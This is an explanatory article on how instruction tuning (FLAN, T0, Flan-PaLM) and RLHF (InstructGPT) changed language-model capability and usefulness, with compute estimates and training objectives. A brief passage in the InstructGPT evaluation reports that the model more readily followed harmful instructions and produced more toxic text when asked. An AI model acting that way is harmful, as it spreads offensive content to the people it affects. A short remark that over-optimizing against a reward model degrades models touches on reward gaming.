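# How instruction tuning and extended reasoning changed AI capability, and how fast

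## Pretraining, post-training and how a gain is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. This phase usually takes most of the computation. Post-training is all the later training, and it turns the pretrained model into one that can hold a conversation, write code on request or work through a mathematics problem.

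Since 2021, two new kinds of post-training have increased what people can get from language models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests stated in ordinary language, led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long written reasoning, began publicly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Both initially cost far less than the pretraining they built on. It is not obvious whether they made the models more able, because a product can also improve when people get easier access to abilities the model already had.

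### What a base model does with a request

Researchers call the pieces of text tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; a common word such as "moon" is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible as

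$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where u_i is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.01, that token adds about −4.6 to the sum; at a probability of 0.5 it adds about −0.7. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the right answer, and this is why pretraining can run over hundreds of billions of tokens.

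The result is a base model, a model with pretraining and nothing more. To write, it picks a likely next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure treats a request differently from any other text. Suppose someone types:

> Write a two-sentence apology to a customer whose parcel arrived late.

A likely continuation (the example is invented) would be:

> Write a two-sentence reply to a customer who wants a refund. Write a two-sentence reminder to a customer who has not paid.

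This is a good prediction, because sentences like the first one appear on the web in worksheets and lists of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise.

Real base models behave this way. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story assignments. They also showed it a piece of code and asked what one of the variables was for. GPT-3 added multiple-choice options A to D but didn't answer the question.

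A base model sometimes gives the right answer but surrounds it with irrelevant text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

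### The stages after pretraining

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example requests paired with answers it should imitate. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the training text now consists only of requests and replies.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes outputs that the second model scores highly more likely. SFT and RLHF make up most of what people mean by instruction tuning.

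The newest stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or code that must pass tests. Papers often call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the model reaches its answer through a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes before the answer), this stage is called reasoning training, and the resulting model is called a reasoning model.

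SFT trains the model to imitate one given answer, token by token. Reinforcement learning scores a whole response that the model has produced, so it can also push the model away from bad responses, and nobody needs to write an ideal answer. But the reward may poorly reflect what people want, particularly when it comes from a model of human preferences. Lambert warns that training too hard against such a reward makes models worse, and that RLHF therefore needs a strong model to start from.

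### Counting the computation

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, estimates that running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much, 6 FLOP, because it also requires calculating how each parameter should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion FLOP, or 3.14 × 10²³ with the exact parameter count.

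Numbers of that size are awkward, so many papers measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a machine running at one petaflop/s would have needed almost ten years.

The 2 FLOP figure matters for the second shift, extended reasoning. Test-time compute is the computation spent on answering a query, as opposed to training the model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. At GPT-3's size each token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes fifty times as much. Either is tiny beside pretraining. A model of this size would have to write about 900 billion tokens, equal to 4.5 billion of the short answers or 90 million of the long ones, before answering queries had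 used as much compute as pretraining. (These estimates leave out the compute for reading the prompt and for the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and takes more compute in long texts.) A reasoning model can therefore appear to need little compute if only its training is counted, yet use a lot when it runs.

### Capability and usefulness

To get good work from a base model, users had to write the request as a text whose natural continuation was the answer. Brown and colleagues distinguished several ways of doing this. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, followed by the new case. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement comes from the prompt.

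The improvement could be very large. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. The model had stored the same facts in all three conditions. Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt. On TriviaQA, also a set of factual questions, the score rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

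A third test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. A base model has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word, so it gives some probability to longer continuations that would also make sense. GPT-3's score depended on the prompt. It was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example and 86.4% with several.

Two different things are therefore worth measuring. Capability is what a skilled user can get from a model with effort. Practical usefulness is what an ordinary request gets. Take an invented case with 100 arithmetic problems, one base model, and two post-training methods, A and B:

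| Problems solved out of 100 | Plain request | Best prompt anyone has found |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 60 |
| After method A | 60 | 60 |
| After method B | 60 | 75 |

Method A triples the model's usefulness without changing its capability, since anyone patient enough to write a good prompt could already get the same results from the base model. Method B helps the ordinary user just as much, and it also solves 15 problems that nobody could get the base model to solve. A tester who only types plain requests will see the same jump from 20 to 60 in both cases and can't tell the two methods apart.

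The right-hand column can understate what a model can do, because it relies on the best prompt anyone has found so far. A better prompt may later show that part of B's advantage was never new ability. Results also vary by chance from one attempt to the next. In the code example above, GPT-3 answered the question on about half of the attempts, according to Ouyang and colleagues, who had picked the prompt to illustrate a failure. A user who tried several times would have got an answer from a model that seemed unable to give one.

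Gains in usefulness can matter as much as gains in ability. Few people benefit from an ability that takes an expert an afternoon of prompt-writing to draw out, but millions can use it as soon as a developer makes it available through a plain request. Still, making an existing ability easier to use is different from giving a model a new one, and it is weaker evidence of what the next model will be able to do.

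Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's instruction tuning this way, saying that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. OpenAI's reason was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves little room to teach the model much. That is a reasonable presumption, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Only a thorough attempt to get the same abilities from the base model could come close to settling the question.

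Lambert extends the idea to post-training in general and compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and then finds most of its speed in the parts added to it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second version changed the post-training, kept most of the pretraining the same, and raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 35 to 48. The result shows how much post-training can change a score, but it doesn't show that the base model already had the abilities behind the 13-point gain, since teaching it new skills would produce the same numbers.

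The rival view is that post-training teaches new skills. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* acknowledges that models kept improving on OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset, with up to 14.3 million training examples, but argues that the vast majority of the gain came early. It also concedes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Lambert has since narrowed the claim in his book, where he expects elicitation to hold for light post-training but probably not for the compute-heavy kind behind the leading models. Van Duijn and colleagues still list the question as open.

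### Cost, baseline and delay

Judging a post-training method requires three figures, each easy to get wrong: its extra cost as a share of the cost of pretraining, its gain over a fair baseline, and the time from first publication to wide use.

Compute looks like the simplest basis for comparing pretraining and post-training. For InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining, 4.9 for the supervised model (about 0.1% of pretraining) and 60 for the model trained with RLHF (about 1.6%). For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining.

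These figures cover only the final runs. Lambert estimates that working out the recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on a smaller model before it had the final one. At the top of that range, developing a method whose final run used 1.6% of pretraining compute would have taken more compute than pretraining. But InstructGPT's developers say that data collection and training, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3. Pretraining also involves trial runs, so comparing only the final runs is reasonable as long as the result isn't treated as the total cost. FLOP counts also exclude the cost of human labor. Lambert estimates that the data budgets that kept open research groups away from RLHF were roughly $100,000 to $1 million.

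The choice of baseline can distort a measured gain more. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to plain GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, but the figure fell to 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. An even split would be 50%, so the better prompt removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's apparent lead, though the remaining lead was still clear. The prompt was a general prefix for all sorts of requests, and a prompt tailored to each task might have narrowed the gap further.

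The size of a benchmark gain also depends on the baseline. If a method let GPT-3 answer 40% of WebQuestions from a plain request, it would nearly triple the zero-shot score of 14.4% but fall slightly short of the 41.5% that GPT-3 reaches with a page of examples in the prompt. Both comparisons are valid, but the zero-shot one measures usefulness, while the few-shot one is closer to measuring capability. Reasoning models require a further correction, because a model that writes fifty times as many tokens per answer should be compared with a baseline that has a similar token allowance. Even with a fair baseline, gains are reported in different units, such as percentage points and preference rates, so some researchers convert them into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement (the compute-equivalent gain).

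The delay between developing a training method and putting it to major use depends on which date is counted as the start. Researchers published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2017, in work on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI had an early instruction-following model on trial with customers in January 2021, made the InstructGPT models the default on its platform in January 2022, and released ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT therefore came five years after the 2017 paper but less than two years after the first customer trial. A later method, direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices without a separate model to predict them, was taken up within months. The paper appeared in May 2023, and no major model used the method until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far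 each training step moves the parameters.

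## FLAN and Flan-PaLM: fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions

GPT-3 often needed worked examples in its prompt to do well. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tried to remove that need with a little more training. Natural language processing researchers had spent years building datasets for single tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The team rewrote 62 of these datasets as instructions in ordinary language and fine-tuned a large base model on all of them together. They called the method instruction tuning and the model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

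Fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions had been tried on a small scale before FLAN. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists several earlier collections of tasks, including Natural Instructions, which appeared in April 2021 with 61 tasks and a fine-tuned model of 140 million parameters. FLAN came out that September, and its base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many.

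### Building FLAN

Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They then wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Each template describes the task in words and leaves gaps for the particular example.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In an invented example, a dataset pairs "The shop closes at noon on Sundays" with "The shop is open on Sunday evening" and labels the pair "no". One template would ask whether the second sentence follows from the first. Another would present the second sentence as a claim and ask the model to check it. Up to three of a dataset's ten templates reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review with a given sentiment instead of judging a review's sentiment. If the answer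 had to come from a fixed set, the prompt ended with a list of the options. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so seem to favor "no".

Wei and colleagues wanted to test whether the model could follow instructions for a kind of task it hadn't been trained on. Training on one inference dataset helps with others, so they held out whole clusters of similar datasets rather than single ones. To test inference, they fine-tuned only on the other clusters and also left out the paraphrase datasets, which pose a similar problem. Each cluster they tested needed its own fine-tuned model, so FLAN is a family of models, each with different clusters held out.

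Each fine-tuning run took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. This was roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion tokens in LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a run used 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 2.3 petaflop/s-days, about half the compute of InstructGPT's supervised stage. It took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Ten such runs, one for each type of task in the evaluation, would use about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. The paper reports that fine-tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining, but its share of compute was much smaller because each step processed fewer tokens.

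### Better than GPT-3, and better than its own base model

FLAN, given no examples in the prompt, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, it also beat GPT-3 with examples. These counts use the prompt template that did best on a separate development set, so they slightly overstate how well FLAN would do for a user who hasn't compared different wordings.

GPT-3 had different pretraining, so LaMDA-PT is the better baseline for measuring what fine-tuning added. The translation scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. All other scores are percentages of correct answers. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

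| Test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

On TriviaQA, instruction tuning tripled the score without examples in the prompt, but adding ten examples also tripled the score of the base model, LaMDA-PT. French translation shows the same pattern, and on Romanian FLAN scored lower than LaMDA-PT with five examples. On these tasks, instruction tuning made the model much more useful but improved its capability only slightly or reduced it. The results were different on inference and StoryCloze. Examples in the prompt did not help LaMDA-PT on ANLI, yet FLAN gained eight points without having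 trained on any inference dataset. Some of that lead may be due to poor prompts, since Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts and did not try to improve them.

Another experiment in the paper gave the base model a much better chance by using prompt tuning, which puts a short series of numerical vectors in front of the input and adjusts them by training, while the model's parameters stay fixed. This searches for a good prompt far more thoroughly than a person could. With a full training set for each task, LaMDA-PT reached 82.0% on RTE, an inference dataset, and FLAN reached 91.7%. FLAN led on all eight datasets in the comparison, and in each case its instruction tuning had left out that type of task. Longpre and colleagues later fine-tuned all the parameters of T5, a smaller Google model, on the target task. T5 did better and learned faster if it had been instruction-tuned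 first. These results are hard to explain if instruction tuning only teaches a model to recognize a request. Some general skill at such tasks seems to have carried over too.

FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks (coreference means working out what a pronoun refers to). Scores fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a test of pronouns. These tasks are written as unfinished sentences or paragraphs, which pretraining already prepares a model to complete, so an instruction adds nothing.

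### Instructions, variety and size

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains depended on the instructions or only on fine-tuning with a mixture of tasks. They fine-tuned a model on bare inputs and outputs, so that an English sentence was followed directly by its French translation. Its average score on four held-out clusters was 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Some drop was likely, because the test used instructions and the model's fine-tuning data had none. A fairer variant put the name of the task and dataset before each input in both training and testing. It scored 47.0, so the wording of the instructions accounted for about eight points.

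Performance on three held-out task clusters also rose as the training mixture grew from one cluster to seven, with no sign of levelling off. Only the sentiment datasets added almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised average performance by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset was hardly better than using one, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten to keep the model from memorising one phrasing.

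FLAN's most disputed result is that the effect of instruction tuning depended on model size. Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

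A parallel project soon cast doubt on that threshold. In October 2021, a month after FLAN, a large collaboration that included Hugging Face and Brown University released T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked the research community for prompts, and 36 contributors in eight countries helped build a pool of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team trained T0 on part of this pool and held out four types of task at once, so it could test a single model on all four. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved on unseen tasks.

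Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement. First, T0 started from T5, which was pretrained largely by filling in missing words, and they considered this a much more effective preparation than predicting the next token. Second, their prompts were longer and more inventive than Google's, and extra prompts per dataset helped in their experiments but not in FLAN's. Nobody had changed one of these factors while holding the other fixed, so the cause remained unresolved. Still, the 3-billion-parameter result shows that the 8-billion-parameter limit was specific to FLAN's base models and training mixture.

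T0's developers also measured how much a prompt's wording affected an untuned model's accuracy. They tested GPT-3 on an inference dataset with ten different prompts. The prompt OpenAI had published scored 58.8%, while the other nine scored roughly at chance, with a median of 53%.

### Flan-PaLM

In October 2022 Google applied the same method to PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. Chung, Hou and colleagues, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), fine-tuned it on 1,836 tasks, and the resulting Flan-PaLM scored an average of 9.4 points higher than PaLM across four sets of difficult tests. These included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that the fine-tuning used 0.2% as much compute as PaLM's pretraining,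 compared with 0.01% for FLAN.

Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on five-shot MMLU (five examples in the prompt), compared with 69.3% for PaLM. The scores aren't directly comparable because Flan-PaLM wrote out its reasoning several times for each question and gave the most common answer (self-consistency), while PaLM answered directly. Part of the six-point difference therefore comes from extra test-time compute.

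The new mixture combined the datasets from FLAN, T0 and Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of some 1,600 tasks, and added dialogue, programming and reasoning data. It used three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, an instruction with examples, and an instruction whose answer includes a chain of thought, a technique first used in prompts in early 2022. Longpre and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. When they removed the chain-of-thought data, the model's few-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 35.2% to 12.0% if it had to reason in steps. Its score on familiar tasks hardly moved, from 74.8% to 73.2%. Without this small amount of reasoning data, which covered far fewer tasks than the other sources, instruction tuning would thus have left the model weak at step-by-step reasoning. Making few-shot prompts just 5% of the mixture improved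 even the model's answers to plain instructions.

The same experiments show how much instruction tuning improved in a year. They fine-tuned the same pretrained 3-billion-parameter T5 on the 2021 FLAN data and on the 2022 collection, so the gain did not come from pretraining. With no examples in the prompt, the 2021 version answered 41.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the 2022 version answered 50.3%. With examples, the score rose from 34.8% to 52.4%.

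Adding tasks brought diminishing returns. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes on between 8 tasks and the full collection. On tasks included in the training mixture, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in larger models. On unseen tasks, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helps about as much as going from 9 to 18. Only the smallest model's performance on unseen tasks peaked before the full set, which fits a milder version of the idea that small models run out of capacity.

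The collection was also less varied than one would expect from 1,836 tasks. More than 1,500 of them came from Super-Natural Instructions, yet leaving that source out of an equal mixture lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, from 47.3% to 46.8%. Leaving out the 62 datasets of the original FLAN lowered it to 45.7%.

### The same model with a different objective

Google also improved PaLM with UL2R, a method that used no instructions and little extra computation. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, continued PaLM's training for 20,000 steps on the same data but with a different objective. The model spent half of this training reading the first part of a passage and writing the rest, and the other half filling in gaps, some a few tokens long and others much longer. They also changed the attention so that every token in the prompt could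 draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. For the 540-billion-parameter model, the extra training used 1.3 billion tokens, added 0.16% to the computation, and took about five days on 512 chips.

Tay and colleagues applied UL2R to a PaLM checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, and the resulting model matched the finished PaLM on an average of 26 language tasks with less than half the compute. They estimated that this saved about 4.4 million chip-hours. They had enough compute for only three such comparisons at this size, so the factor of two is a rough estimate, but unlike the FLAN experiments, theirs measured the benefit directly in pretraining compute.

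The gains were uneven. UL2R raised the finished PaLM's score from 69.3% to 70.7% on MMLU and from 55.3% to 67.0% on Navigate, a task that asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Even the 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM on Navigate. Tay and colleagues attribute this to the change in attention, which lets the model take in the whole route before it answers. UL2R added no new text, so it can't have taught PaLM new facts, but it shows that a tiny amount of further training can change what a model does with the facts it has, even without tasks or instructions.

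UL2R and Flan can be combined, but most of the improvement came from Flan. Wei and Tay report that Flan-U-PaLM, which had UL2R followed by instruction tuning, beat plain PaLM by 10% on the four sets of tests, little more than Flan-PaLM's 9.4 points. Flan-U-PaLM scored 75.4% on MMLU, also with self-consistency.

### Task collections in later training recipes

FLAN's tasks came from existing research datasets, and its instructions were typically a single sentence. Chatbot users mostly want help with other tasks, and OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 data. Instruction tuning soon came to rely on conversations and on answers generated by other models, but the old collections stayed in use, sometimes at a different stage of training.

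OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trains on FLAN data before post-training begins. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of it in the model's mid-training mix, the smaller and more selective set of text used after the main pretraining run. That is about 70 times as many tokens as the original FLAN run processed. Training on instruction data this early complicates any later comparison between base and post-trained models, because a model that has seen this much of it is no longer a base model in the sense GPT-3 was.

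FLAN makes up a small part of the training data for the Allen Institute's next model, Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data table for the ordinary chat version, in which FLAN supplies 89,981 of the 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples (about 4%) and 16,120 of roughly 150,000 preference pairs. For the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists no FLAN data among about 2.3 million supervised examples, most of which are mathematics, code and precisely worded instructions. FLAN does supply 19,660 of the 200,000 prompts in that version's preference stage. A strong model writes the preferred answer to each prompt and a much weaker one writes the rejected answer, so the training uses FLAN's questions without the short answers that came with them.

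## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: training on human preferences

FLAN drew on existing research datasets, but OpenAI could also study the requests that customers sent to GPT-3 through its API, an interface that lets outside programs call a model. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT around those requests in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a second model to predict how people would rank GPT-3's outputs, and used the second model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

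### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors wrote answers to 12,725 prompts. They also wrote 11,295 of those prompts themselves, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely typed plain instructions. OpenAI trained an early model on part of this data, opened it to customers in January 2021, and collected the prompts they typed on its test page, after notifying them that it would. Customers supplied 80% of the 33,000 prompts for the second training step and all 31,000 for the third.

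In the supervised step, the team trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop, but people's ratings of its answers kept rising. Matching a demonstrator's exact words is evidently a rough guide to whether people will like an answer, which is a good reason to ask people directly which answers they prefer.

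In the second step, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 rankings yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. The team used them to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, or score. For each ranking, the loss that training minimizes is

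$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here s_w is the score of the response the labeler preferred, and s_l is the score of the other. Written in full, a score is r_θ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response and θ denotes the reward model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that the labeler would choose the first response. The sum covers all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a ranking of K responses. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

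If the two responses get the same score, the forecast is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred response leads by two points, the forecast is 88% and the pair adds 0.13. If it trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of responses labelers preferred relative to the ones they rejected, and it does so most strongly for pairs the model ranked in the wrong order.

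The team tested whether a reward model learns only the tastes of the labelers it trains on. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained separate reward models, each on data from four of the groups. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the group left out. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

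### The reinforcement learning objective

In the third step, the model receives a customer's prompt, writes one response, and gets the reward model's score for it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the parameters in limited steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. The team ran 256,000 of these rounds, about eight for each prompt. The quantity to maximize is

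$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The model being trained has parameters φ, and π_φ^RL(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The corresponding probability from the supervised model, from which reinforcement learning started, is π^SFT(y | x). The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's own responses, and the second is over passages of ordinary pretraining text. The constants β and γ weight the second and third terms; OpenAI used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

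The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose the model in training writes a 100-token response and gives each token 1.5 times the probability that the starting model would have given it. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole response is 100 × 0.405, or about 41, and the penalty is 0.81 points. The drift increases the total only if it raises the reward by more than 0.81, a lead at which the reward model predicts that 69% of labelers would prefer the new response.

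The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on responses from OpenAI's existing models, and its scores become less reliable as text differs more from those responses. Labelers gave poor ratings both when β was 0 and when it was 2, and values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

The third term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. OpenAI added it to recover performance the model had lost on public benchmarks.

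### What the labelers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers compared the outputs of different models, rated each output from 1 to 7, and answered questions such as whether it followed the instruction. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, repeated the comparisons and reached similar results.

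The best-known result is that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix. To find that prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out prefixes on GPT-3, then used the reward model to choose among them. Most users would spend less than an hour, but a thorough search for the best prompt would take much longer.

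InstructGPT also beat the supervised model of the same size in 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons. This is the most direct evidence for the value of training on preferences, because both models had learned from human demonstrations but only InstructGPT was then trained on the rankings.

On tasks that should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results for toxic language were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. InstructGPT was also better at following harmful instructions, so its outputs were more toxic than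 GPT-3's when the prompt asked for offensive language.

To compare their data with the research collections, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0's, using about 900,000 examples of each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4% of the time. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. What customers asked for explains much of this:

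| Type of request | Share of API prompts |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarizing | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Research datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of the requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. InstructGPT also had an advantage in the comparison because its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts. The comparison shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor match for OpenAI's customers, but it isn't a general ranking of the three methods.

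### What the training cost

For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took only 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

The percentage does not include the labelers' work. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote 13,000 answers and ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, plus 18,000 more for validation. OpenAI did not publish the hours. At an assumed ten minutes per ranking, the 33,000 alone would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. A company that could train GPT-3 can afford that, but the work grows with every new kind of request the developers want to cover, and faster chips don't reduce it.

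It also leaves out OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of its realistic prompts by using an early model. A research group without a product could not easily collect prompts this way.

### The comparison with a model a hundred times larger

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from the 1.3-billion-parameter result that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They limited the claim to the kinds of requests their customers sent, and within that limit the evidence supports it well. The small model and GPT-3 share an architecture. Labelers still preferred the small model when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix, and their preference for InstructGPT models did not change much on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The small model also needs far less compute to run, at about 2.6 billion FLOP per token compared with 350 billion.

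On the paper's own benchmarks, the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT on all eight tests run with worked examples in the prompt. It scored 79.1% to 55.9% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and 39.9 to 27.7 on translation from French. On TruthfulQA, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned model of its own size. The hundredfold figure therefore measures usefulness rather than overall capability. In many of the comparisons, labelers were probably choosing between a modest answer to the question and a stronger model's fluent text that did not address it.

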